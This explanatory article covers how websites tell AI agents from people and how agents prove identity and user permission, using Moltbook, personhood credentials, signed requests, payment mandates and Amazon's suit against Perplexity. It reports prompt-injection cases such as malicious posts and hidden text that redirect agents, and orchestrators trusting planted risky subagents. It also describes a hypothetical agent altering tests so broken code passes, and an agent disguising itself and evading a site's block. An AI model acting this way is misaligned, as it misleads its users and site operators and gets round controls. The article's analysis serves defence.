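The orchestrators also gave warnings too little weight. When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky response, they still acted on that response in 72% of cases on average. When all four subagents had replied and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available 84% of the time, but the orchestrators acted on it only 25% of the time.

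Mao and colleagues then tried several defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in three agent programs. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, mostly those of how well the orchestrator noticed risks and responded to evidence. But the score for final harm got slightly worse in two of the three programs.

Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three programs, from 17.6 to 24.1 in the worst case and by a negligible 0.2 points in another. Cryptographic identity can stop one agent from posing as another, but it might not help when an orchestrator gives too much weight to a model's name, because the orchestrator will give it just as much weight when the name is real.

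### A social network with a test for being an AI

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People could watch but weren't supposed to post. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at set intervals and has it read instructions from files, including one that describes its personality. Meta bought the site in March.

An account on Moltbook has to show that it is a machine. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents there and describe the test in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. After an agent submits a post or comment, the site can reply with a short arithmetic word problem disguised with stray symbols. The agent has to find the two numbers, work out whether to add, subtract, multiply or divide, and return the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. Others can't see the post or comment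 until the agent solves the problem, and ten failures lead to suspension.

Moltbook's test is a reverse CAPTCHA, so it works only if people find it hard. But the test is simple arithmetic, which most people can do in the five minutes allowed. 10a Labs (2026) confirms in *When Agents Talk* that people could pass by hand or with a language model's help, then post through the interface meant for agents. If people and agents pass equally often, a pass is no evidence of which of them is posting.

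A shorter time limit would keep out people working by hand but not people using a chatbot, which is almost free. Bot operators, by contrast, had to pay CAPTCHA farms for human help. Testing what a machine can do can't rule out that a person is telling it what to write.

In its first days, the site had even more basic weaknesses. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found its database unprotected. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 human accounts operated them, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed system let people post as any agent. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, and when it reopened on 3 February, every agent had to log in again.

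A test for being an AI also gives little protection against a Sybil attack, because adding another agent takes even less effort than having a person solve a CAPTCHA. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments on Moltbook, nearly all of them on a single day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests coordinated automation. 10a Labs found spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Those accounts may well have been run by machines, as the rules required, but their posts weren't independent contributions.

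The posts could also be dangerous to the agents that read them. 10a Labs classified 18.3% of 228,684 posts as harmful, but most of these were in a category for manipulative language that it says may be too broad. The 1.5% that it classed as malicious, which a security expert also reviewed, is a firmer figure. These posts included attempts to steal passwords and to persuade agents to install untrusted software. Following such a post would cause the same damage whether a person or another agent had written it.

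### Telling people from agents by when they post

Li tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were directing. An OpenClaw agent typically checks Moltbook every few hours, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced, while a person who prompts an agent to post can do so at any moment. Li measured how regular each account was with the coefficient of variation:

**coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap**

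An account with gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours scores about 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

The data cover fourteen days and include 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, the minimum the method requires. Li classed 15.3% of these accounts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% fell in between.

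Regular posting at all hours is good evidence of automation, but, as Lewis (2026) points out in *Autoreflection*, irregular posting is much weaker evidence of a person. An agent may wake early because somebody mentioned it, or stop because its owner closed a laptop or ran out of credit. It can also check the site and decide not to post. Wilson and colleagues ran agents that woke every 20 minutes but were instructed to write a new post only "if inspired". Such an agent could look human-influenced without anyone prompting it.

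Moltbook's shutdown could cause the same mistake. If an agent posts every four hours but the site goes offline, the gaps between its posts might be 4, 4, 4 and 48 hours, which gives a score of about 1.3. The method would count this agent as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the 48-hour gap. Li's results depend heavily on the period chosen. Over all fourteen days, 15.3% of accounts looked autonomous, but 39.3% did between 7 and 10 February.

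Li treats the shutdown as the main confirmation of the method, because neither the content of the posts nor the details of the accounts' owners matched the timing categories. Among accounts that posted within six hours of the restart, 87.7% were irregular, which Li attributes to people returning first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped over the next few days, and attributes this to automated agents resuming before people did. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown offers less support than Li suggests.

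### Who started the viral posts

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism and declare their hostility to humanity. Li traced six such themes to their earliest posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. People who took these posts as signs of machine consciousness may have been deceived, but that is a different problem from software trusting the wrong source.

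Three themes (consciousness, Crustafarianism and promoting cryptocurrency) began with irregular accounts. The account behind the first hostile manifesto fell between Li's categories, but posts like it became about one-seventh as common after the restart. Li takes this drop as a sign that people had been driving them. Agents often wrote about "my human" because Moltbook's instructions suggested sharing something they had helped their human with. The evidence on a supposed secret language was mixed.

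This is weaker evidence of human authorship than it seems. Only four of the six originating accounts had a usable timing score. Since 15.3% of all scored accounts were autonomous, the chance that four picked at random would include no autonomous account is 0.847⁴, or about 51%. Li's findings make it unsafe to present the posts as spontaneous machine behaviour, but they don't establish that people wrote them.

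Some agents on the site were almost certainly automated. Lewis examined one called eudaemon_0, which wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. It sometimes published two comments of more than 500 characters within a few thousandths of a second of each other. It mostly wrote about security and warned others about malicious instructions on the site.

### The machine that failed the machine test

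Moltbook later suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a test meant to check that it was an AI, even though the account showed some of the clearest signs of automation on the site. A person with a calculator could pass the same test. Moltbook has since reinstated the account.

Lewis also notes that the test may favour the agents that are easiest to hijack, because it asks an agent to act on text from an outside website, which a careful agent should be reluctant to do. For example, eudaemon_0 had advised other agents to read Moltbook only through a temporary helper that has no passwords and returns just a summary, so that a hidden command in a post could do little harm. An agent protected in this way couldn't answer a challenge that arrived through the site's content. Lewis doesn't claim that this is why eudaemon_0 failed.

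Moltbook could make the test fairer to cautious agents by sending the challenge through a separate channel that their owners have approved, but a person could still answer it.

### What agents pick up from one another

Even a perfect test for being an AI would show only whether an AI runs an account, not whether its posts are true. On 4 February an agent called SHAKEAI announced on Moltbook that eudaemon_0 had merged with its system. Six minutes later eudaemon_0 replied that this was a fabrication and told readers to check a post's author before trusting it. Both could have passed such a test, so it couldn't have settled which of them to believe.

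Agents on the site also adopted one another's ideas, usually without recording where they came from. Lewis traces one such idea to an agent called AI-Noon, which described the *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars check before they accept a saying of the Prophet as authentic. Another agent, eudaemon_0, adopted the idea as a way to vet software and agents' memory files, and it spread. Of 4,618 posts and comments by other agents that used the word, 69% named neither agent, and only 34 named AI-Noon. An agent that saw the idea in a hundred posts might count a hundred supporters, although they could all have copied it from one place.

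Bad habits could spread in the same way. Suppose an agent asked to fix a program instead alters the tests so the broken program passes. If its teammates can see that this earned credit, they may copy it, even if each would have looked honest when tested alone. A supervisor who rejects the first cheat may be too late to prevent this, because the other agents have already seen how it works.

A human colleague's cheat might spread just as easily, so this is no reason to prefer people, but it is another reason why a machine label doesn't justify more trust than a human one. The risky subagents that Mao and colleagues planted were AI systems, so labelling them accurately would not have revealed their private instructions. An orchestrator would have had to check the work itself to catch them.

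## Proving that a person is present

A website could ask visitors for proof that they passed an earlier check, in a setting where imitation is much harder, instead of judging whether they seem human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a digital token for this, called a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real, unique person without showing which one. The idea relies on the fact that AI can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

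The proposal requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to use the credential to track its holder across sites, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. These requirements are hard to meet together, because an issuer usually has to recognise people to avoid giving anyone a second credential.

### From enrolment to an account

Suppose a state offers a credential to everyone with a tax number, one of the options Adler and colleagues mention, and a resident called Ana applies.

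1. The issuer checks Ana's tax number, confirms that nobody has used it to get a credential before, and marks it as used.
2. Ana's phone creates two matching keys, which are very large numbers. The private key stays on her phone, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys.
3. When Ana joins a forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum of a statement without revealing anything else. The statement is that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list.

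The forum can confirm that its visitor is on the list, but not which entry is hers. This hides Ana well when the list has millions of holders, but gives her little protection when it has only ten.

The forum also has to stop Ana from signing up twice. Her phone therefore puts her private key and the forum's name through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse:

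**pseudonym = one-way function (private key, name of the site)**

Cryptographers call this kind of result a nullifier. The zero-knowledge proof covers the calculation too, so Ana can't invent a pseudonym. If she tries to join the forum again, her phone produces the same pseudonym, and the forum finds it in its records. A shop has a different name, which produces an unrelated pseudonym, so the forum and the shop wouldn't find a match if they compared their records.

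The calculation has to use the private key. If it used the public key, the issuer could run the function on each key in its list until one produced Ana's pseudonym.

This hides only the credential. The two sites can still link Ana's accounts if she gives both the same email address or if her browser has a distinctive fingerprint.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes a simpler version that uses existing web standards. The issuer checks a person and then signs a fixed number of random tokens without seeing them. A website can verify the signature, but the issuer can't recognise a token when somebody uses it. These tokens work well for admitting readers to a page but less well for limiting accounts, because they contain no pseudonym. A person with 30 tokens a month could open 30 accounts on one site, and the site couldn't recognise someone it had banned.

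### Documents, irises and devices

What a credential proves depends on what the issuer checked. The table compares three routes.

| Route | What a valid proof shows | What a second one requires | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | A state has issued identity data to the holder | A false identity, or documents from another country | EU wallets due by December 2026 |
| World ID | The holder's irises matched nobody already enrolled | Another person's eyes | About 18 million people, by World's own count |
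| Device attestation | The request comes from a genuine device | Another device | In use by Apple and Cloudflare |

EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital wallet containing identity data that is unique within that state. A European Commission paper accepts that having this data would be enough to indicate a human user, if something limits its reuse. But as Porcelli explains, the first wallets fall short of both of Adler and colleagues' requirements. Websites that receive the data in its ordinary form can compare records to recognise the same person. Specifications exist for hiding the data with zero-knowledge proofs, but the EU's reference app doesn't enable them. Wallets can also create a separate pseudonym for each site, but users can delete one and get another, so a pseudonym doesn't limit anyone to one account.

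World ID comes closer to the 2024 design. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises and checks that the person hasn't enrolled before. The person can then give websites a zero-knowledge proof with a different nullifier for each context. World reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and the number has since roughly tripled to 18 million, still only about 0.2% of the world's population. In October 2026 World made its app available in more than 150 countries, but people must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

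World also launched tools for banks that month. According to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026), they combine liveness checks, credentials and verification of AI agents. No bank had publicly signed up at launch. A related product for Zoom puts a "Human" badge on a participant's video after comparing the Orb's photograph with a new selfie and the video feed. The Zoom product's first partners include Bain Capital and Pantera Capital. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) points out that Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm have bought World's currency, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

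The proposal has a connection to World. Two of its three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World. An employee of Tools for Humanity, World's developer, contributed to the proposal's ideas. Adler and colleagues say they don't endorse World ID or any other particular system.

Device attestation proves much less. With Apple's Private Access Tokens, the manufacturer vouches that a device is genuine, an issuer signs a token, and the website accepts it in place of a CAPTCHA. The token doesn't show that anyone is holding the device. An AI agent on a real phone can pass, and one person can own a hundred genuine devices. If a second-hand phone costs $60 and passes 1,000 checks a day for a year, a thousand passes cost about 16 cents, well below the $1 to $4 that CAPTCHA farms charged. That rate is an assumption, and a manufacturer or website could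 allow far fewer passes. But Porcelli notes that a draft standard for limiting the number of tokens expired.

Reddit's use of passkeys and Face ID has a similar weakness. Both methods show that somebody unlocked a device, which is useful evidence against simple bots, but they don't show that the person has only one account.

### One person, one vote and a thousand comments

In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation. A personhood credential could help with only part of this kind of abuse.

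Suppose a town holds an online vote on a new road, and 1,000 residents take part. A campaigner also votes from 9,000 fake accounts. Her share of the vote is

**share = her accounts ÷ (1,000 + her accounts)**

which is 90%. If each account needs a credential and she has only one, her share drops to 0.1%. If 49 friends lend her theirs, she controls 50 accounts and 4.8% of the vote. The credential has made the vote much harder to rig without identifying a single voter.

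The town also invites comments, and each of the other residents posts one. The campaigner has a program post 1,000 from her single account, so she supplies half of the comments. The town can fix that by allowing one comment per account. But if the residents all asked a chatbot to write theirs, every comment would be machine-written even though every account belongs to a different person.

So the credential is good evidence of how many people took part, but almost no evidence of who wrote the words. Porcelli accepts this limit, and Adler and colleagues say they don't aim to rid websites of AI-written text. The credential may be enough for a town that wants to know how many residents oppose the road, but it doesn't help a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil wrote an essay.

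### Lending, selling and handing over

A credential should be harder to sell in bulk than a solved CAPTCHA, because a worker at a CAPTCHA farm can solve thousands of puzzles a day but could use a credential to open only one account per site. At farm prices, 10,000 solved CAPTCHAs cost $10 to $40. Opening 10,000 credential-protected accounts on one site would take 10,000 willing people, and paying them even $5 each would cost $50,000.

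Adler and colleagues add that sellers would demand a high price for their only credential. This seems too optimistic, because a separate pseudonym for each site lets people sell their accounts one at a time. Someone who never uses dating sites could open an account on one, sell it and lose nothing elsewhere. The price might then be little more than pay for a few minutes' work. The limit would still force the buyer to find a new person for every account.

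Some holders have already rented out their credentials. According to Porcelli, an earlier system called Idena tested people at set times to confirm that they were human, and users rented their keys to "puppeteers". Biometric Update reports that Thai officials investigating World described a scheme that hired people to scan their irises for coins that others would use. Because the scheme was about the coins, it is only indirect evidence about the sale of accounts. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that systems like World ID keep their guarantees only if people can't resell or share the credential and AI agents can't generate it.

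An issuer can make it harder to lend a credential by checking again that the holder is the person who enrolled. World's app can compare a new selfie with the photograph the Orb took at enrollment, so a borrower would need the lender's face at each check. The lender could still take the selfie and then hand over the account.

The same is true when people let an AI agent use a genuine session. Ana can prove her personhood, log in and let her assistant do the rest. Porcelli's design permits this as long as the agent stays within her allowance, and the website can't distinguish the pages she fetches from those the agent fetches. A dating site might forbid this, but Adler and colleagues concede that the site would struggle to detect agents that take over after sign-up. To learn which agent is acting, and with whose permission, a website would need a credential for the agent as well.

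One check keeps Zoom's badge active for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. At the end of a 30-day period, the badge is evidence only that the right person was in front of the camera a month earlier. More frequent checks would make it stronger evidence that the person is there now, but would take more of people's time, as CAPTCHAs do.

### When someone steals a credential

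If Ana loses her phone, the issuer can cancel her credential only if it kept a link between her and her key, and keeping that link gives it a more sensitive database to protect. Without the link, it could give her a new credential and leave the old one active, but then anyone could collect credentials by claiming a loss every week.

Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a compromise. If credentials last a month, a thief can use Ana's for at most a month, and she never waits longer than that for a replacement. But if each renewal creates a new private key, it also gives her a new pseudonym on every site. A user banned in May could return in June, and one person could open a new account every month.

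A forum can prevent the second problem by requiring every account to submit a fresh proof each month, since a person's current pseudonym can support only one account. This requirement doesn't keep out the banned user. Renewing the old key would, but it would also renew any copy the thief had made.

### People who can't get a credential

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues. An iris scan doesn't require documents, but the person must be able to reach an Orb. Apple's tokens require an Apple device.

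Proponents reply that several issuers with different requirements could reach more people than one, and that websites could reserve credentials for optional features. They also note that existing checks exclude people. One of their examples is a man who speaks through an AI version of his own voice and keeps failing companies' checks for synthetic speech. A credential could show that he is a person regardless of how he sounds.

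This is a strong argument for offering credentials as an alternative to other checks, but it doesn't justify requiring them. Even an optional credential could become necessary in practice. Adler and colleagues themselves warn that readers may discount what unverified people say, or even call it disinformation. A refugee who can't enrol could still post, but other people might not take the posts seriously.

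### What privacy regulators object to

A website may learn nothing about Ana's identity, but the issuer had to examine her documents or her body. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, sent Tools for Humanity a formal warning before the company's planned return to the country. According to PPC Land, this was neither a fine nor a ban. The company had argued that it doesn't process specially protected biometric data because its purpose isn't to identify anyone. The AEPD answered in its *Advertencia* (2026) that a code made from someone's irises to check that they are unique may well be biometric data.

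The regulator also distinguished between two uses of biometrics. Comparing a person with their own stored record, as a phone does when it unlocks, can be fairly unintrusive. Searching for a person among many others usually needs a much stronger justification. A biometric issuer that allows one credential per person has to do this kind of search to check that a newcomer doesn't match anyone already enrolled.

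Tools for Humanity replies that it has published the Orb's hardware design, leaves users in control of their biometric data and can check uniqueness without transferring or storing sensitive data. The AEPD was not fully persuaded that users control their data, because they seem to need the company's own app to reach the data on their phones. Biometric Update reported that when a German regulator found that World had broken EU privacy law, the company said the decision concerned an old database it no longer used.

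Several regulators have objected to paying people for scans, because a poor person may find it hard to refuse the money. In November 2025, Thailand banned World's scans and ordered the company to delete 1.2 million of them (The Record, *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*, 2025). Kenya's High Court and the Philippine regulator also decided that the rewards had undermined consent. Brazil has kept its ban on paying for iris scans (OECD, *Brazil Maintains Ban on Iris Scan Payments Amid AI Privacy Concerns*, 2025).

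World has contested some of these decisions. Biometric Update reports that it planned a court challenge in Thailand and an appeal in the Philippines, where it complained of a "sudden change in interpretation". For Spain, it proposed replacing the cryptocurrency with services and digital subscriptions. That may reduce the pressure on people who need cash, but it would still reward them for agreeing to a scan.

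The trouble extends beyond iris scans. Yoti, a digital identity company, stopped offering its Digital ID app to new users in Spain on 10 September 2026 after the AEPD fined it €950,000 over biometric data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* that a court appeal could restore the app.

### Who controls the issuers

If many websites require a credential, its issuer can decide who takes part in much of the internet. A hostile government could refuse to give dissidents credentials or revoke the ones they have. In Porcelli's system, revocation stops a person from getting new tokens, but their existing tokens work until they expire. Websites would gain power too, because a person banned by mistake could no longer open another account.

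A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. The privacy protections make this hard to catch because a website can't trace a credential back to its holder, so it can't tell an invented person from a real one.

Adler and colleagues propose outside audits, open-source software and several competing issuers, so that people can avoid an issuer they distrust. But competition may not last. In US states that require websites to check visitors' ages, one company serves more than 60% of the sites that do so, according to a study Porcelli cites.

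Having more issuers also weakens the limit on accounts. If a site accepts several, and each allows a person *k* accounts there, the most that one person can open is

**accounts per person = k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + …**

With three issuers that each allow one account, Ana can have three. Adler and colleagues consider this acceptable because three fake voices do far less harm than a hundred. But the formula works only if every issuer is honest. If a fourth sells credentials to anyone who pays, the site can't effectively limit accounts per person until it stops accepting that issuer's credentials, and people who enrolled there honestly then lose their access.

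## Identifying an agent and the person it acts for

A personhood credential can show that a customer is a unique person, but not whether the assistant using her account has her permission to buy anything. Another approach would let an agent identify itself as a machine. The agent would prove which service it belongs to and, when money is involved, what its user has allowed it to do. A shop can have one of these proofs without the other.

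### One signed request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for automated software to sign its web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their document, last revised in August, is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not yet a standard.

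Suppose Ana asks a shopping assistant for the price of a kettle.

1. The company that runs the assistant keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at an address on its own website.
2. The assistant writes an ordinary request for the shop's kettle page. It adds the address of the public key, the current time and an expiry time, and signs these together with the shop's domain name.
3. The shop's server fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature. A company that handles the shop's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can do this instead.
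4. The shop applies its own policy. It might show the page, limit how many pages the assistant can fetch, or refuse.

Websites already recognise honest bots by their names and network addresses, but anyone can copy a name. Cloud companies rent out network addresses, so an address may not show who is using it, and a block of dedicated addresses is expensive. A signature is much harder to fake, because it requires the private key. Shops can also still recognise the company after it replaces its keys, because they identify it by its web address.

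A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. The shop learns which company sent it only if it knows who controls the address. Meunier and Major add that the signature is not evidence that the agent is harmless or authorized to make the request. An operator whose address gets blocked can set up another, so the method is better for admitting known agents than for keeping out bad ones.

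The signature also doesn't show that Ana wanted the request. If hidden text on a product page tricks her assistant into ordering ten kettles, the order still has a valid signature. Worley (2026) reports in *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working* that the IETF group working on the standard has deliberately left out authenticating the user. Worley, whose company sells fraud prevention, points out that the person behind a signed agent could be a fraudster with a stolen identity. He recommends looking at the customer's account history, which is hard to fake, though he concedes that it is easier to steal.

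The draft also allows a signature that covers the shop's domain name but not the page, the type of request or its contents. Anyone who intercepted the request for the kettle page could attach its signature to a different request to that shop until the signature expired, and the draft recommends only that signatures expire within 24 hours. To buy anything as Ana, the thief would also need her login. Agents can also sign the rest of the request, and they should do so for purchases.

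### A permission with limits

Delegated authority is a checkable permission from a person or organisation that lets an agent do stated things on their behalf. For example, suppose Ana wants an agent to buy a kettle from either of two shops before six o'clock on Friday, and will pay up to $60. Her phone's wallet app records these terms and the agent's public key. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the phone signs them.

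On Thursday the agent finds a kettle for $45 at the first shop. It signs the order with its own key and sends it with Ana's permission. The shop checks that a bank or wallet company it trusts vouches for Ana's key, that her key signed the permission, and that the agent named in the permission signed the order. It also checks that it is one of the two shops and that the deadline hasn't passed. The last check is the money:

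**spent so far + price of this order ≤ limit**

Ana's agent has spent nothing, and $45 is less than $60, so the sale goes through.

But the shop can't tell from the permission what the agent has already spent. If the agent orders another $45 kettle from the second shop, that shop also receives a valid permission and a price under $60. Unless someone such as Ana's bank keeps a running total and approves each payment, she ends up with two kettles and a bill for $90. The shop also has to ask someone whether Ana has withdrawn her permission, because if she changes her mind on Wednesday, it still looks valid until Friday.

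Limits reduce what a misled agent can cost its user, but they don't prevent it from being misled. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* gives the example of a user who asks an agent for the cheapest hotel room. The agent then reads text planted on the hotel's page saying that the user has changed their mind and wants a big suite. If the limit were $300, the cheapest room $120 and the suite $290, booking the suite would pass every check and waste $170. A lower limit would block the booking, but to set one, the user would need to know roughly what a room costs.

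### Who grants, checks and withdraws permission

Payment companies have their own reasons to want such permissions. Visa warned in October 2025 that merchants' bot detection "can mistakenly block legitimate agentic transactions" (quoted by Worley). Three schemes launched that autumn divide the work of identifying an agent and the person it acts for in different ways.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's consent in signed documents called mandates. If Ana is present at checkout, she signs for the exact contents of the cart. If she isn't, she signs a mandate in advance with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline, like her permission for the kettle. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signed request as Web Bot Auth, but Visa vets the agents and provides the public keys that shops use to check them. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and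 the payment company Stripe, gives the shop a payment token limited to one seller, a maximum amount and a set period.

The table compares the schemes as their developers launched them.

| Scheme | Who grants permission | Who checks it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user signs a mandate | The shop and the companies handling the payment | The mandate expires, or the wallet or card issuer refuses to pay |
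| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa approves the agent, and the cardholder authorises the payment separately | The shop checks the agent's signature, and Visa and the card issuer check the payment | Visa withdraws its approval of the agent, or the issuer refuses to pay |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The buyer confirms the purchase, and the payment company issues a token | The payment company, when the shop charges the token | The token expires, or the payment company cancels it |

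Of these, an AP2 mandate is the most direct evidence that Ana agreed to a purchase. A signature under Visa's scheme mainly shows the shop that the agent has passed Visa's vetting, while Stripe's token shows that a payment on those terms should go through. In all three, a financial company can block the payment. Because that company sees the payments to both shops, this also solves the problem of the second kettle.

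None of the schemes can show whether the agent was misled, but a signed mandate can still help afterwards. If Ana complains about the suite, the record shows whether the agent broke her terms or she signed terms that were too loose.

### Valid identities and untrustworthy agents

An agent with a valid identity may be one of hundreds that belong to the same owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for identifying agents without a central registry, and assumes that an attacker can register identities and copy models at almost no cost. Suppose a shop sells limited-edition trainers and allows each agent one pair. A reseller with 500 agents can buy 500 pairs, all with genuine signatures, because the signatures don't limit how many agents one person can run.

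The proposal links each agent to a human owner through a signed delegation, so a shop could count owners instead of agents. This helps only if fake owners are hard to create. Ramil and colleagues let people keep their existing identifiers, which could be as simple as an email address, and a reseller can also open 500 email accounts. To enforce a limit of one pair per person, the shop would still need proof that each owner is a unique person.

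Swapped models are harder to detect. A company could get its agent approved while it runs a careful model, then switch to a cheaper or malicious one. Its signatures would stay valid because they depend on the key, not the model. Ramil and colleagues therefore add a hash of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The hash is a short code that changes if the weights do. But a shop can't tell from the hash which model is actually running. Special hardware can verify this, but the proposal leaves it out so that more systems can take part.

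The proposal compares how the agent behaves with how it should behave. In one example, an agent's documentation specifies responses within 200 milliseconds, but over 30 days the agent takes 220. Ramil and colleagues accept that the model may have drifted, its server may be overloaded, or someone may have tampered with it. The mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that the model was swapped. They note that more measurements and tighter tolerances improve the check, but tighter tolerances would also flag more legitimate agents on slow days. A replacement model that matched the original's speed and refusal rate could pass.

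The proposal also covers agents that exceed their budget or keep acting after their permission ends. One sample delegation allows trades of up to $50,000 during 2025. An agent could move $1 million in 20 permitted trades, so a cap on each trade does not remove the need for a running total, like Ana's $60.

### Why an agent might stay quiet

All of this assumes that agents want to identify themselves. In the test of Cloudflare's free controls by Wang and colleagues, the only agent that failed to get through was the one that apparently had. For an agent company, declaring its agent pays only when

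**share admitted if declared × value of a visit > share admitted if disguised × value of a visit − expected penalty for hiding**

Suppose a visit is worth $1, and websites admit half of the agents that declare themselves and 95% of those that don't. Declaring would then be more profitable only if the expected penalty for hiding were more than 45 cents a visit. Websites can increase the expected penalty with better detection or lawsuits. They can also make declaring more attractive, for example by letting signed agents fetch more pages or skip the CAPTCHA.

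Browser makers have faced a similar choice for decades. Many websites turn off features for browsers they don't recognise, so a new browser often copies the name of a popular one. Even Chrome's identification text includes the names Mozilla and Safari, as Educated Guesswork explains. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, sends the same text as Chrome.

That history is a fair reason for copying the name, but not for refusing to identify the agent in any other way. Meunier and Major expect that an agent may need to look like an ordinary browser so that pages display properly. Such an agent can still sign its requests.

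### Amazon and Perplexity

In a lawsuit, Amazon alleges that the Comet agent "covertly poses as a human customer" by identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon's argument depends on the usual inference that a person is using Chrome, although the browser's name doesn't directly show who is shopping.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. Perplexity declined to send an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) objected that this evasion interfered with its efforts to manage security risks, and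 it sued in November.

In March 2026 a federal district court temporarily barred Comet's agent from Amazon's store. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit appeals court soon paused that order. The appeals court overturned it on 4 August.

The case concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet's agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating it. But the customer's browser makes every request to Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers and that the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals simply for using an AI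 browser.

The ruling treats the user as the one who acts, which fits the idea of delegated authority. It doesn't give every agent a right to access every shop. Ropes & Gray note that an agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers might get a different result. In a footnote, the judges said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), quotes the footnote in his comments on the article and asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users instead.

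On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depended on how Comet works, so new evidence about that could matter a great deal.

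The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. If Amazon's account is right, Amazon recognised Muse even though it didn't identify itself. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

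### When the law requires an AI to say so

Most laws on AI disclosure protect people who deal with an AI, not websites that receive its requests. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that anyone interacting directly with one knows it is AI, unless this is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly asks.

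An agent that loads a shop's kettle page usually deals only with software, so these duties don't clearly apply. If the same agent opened a chat with a human sales assistant, the EU rule could apply because there would be a person to inform.

The duty to identify an agent to a website therefore comes mostly from the website's own terms. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, and the notice shown to Muse's users reminded them that Amazon's customers have agreed to those conditions. Such terms bind customers more clearly than they bind a company whose agent runs in a customer's browser. Customers may also not know what their agent sends.

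### Who decides which agents may use the web

If websites admit only agents they recognise, a few large companies could decide which agents are worth building. Cloudflare already keeps a directory of verified bots and can check signatures for the many websites behind its network. Visa decides which agents join its scheme. A new developer's agent can sign every request correctly and still be refused because websites don't recognise it.

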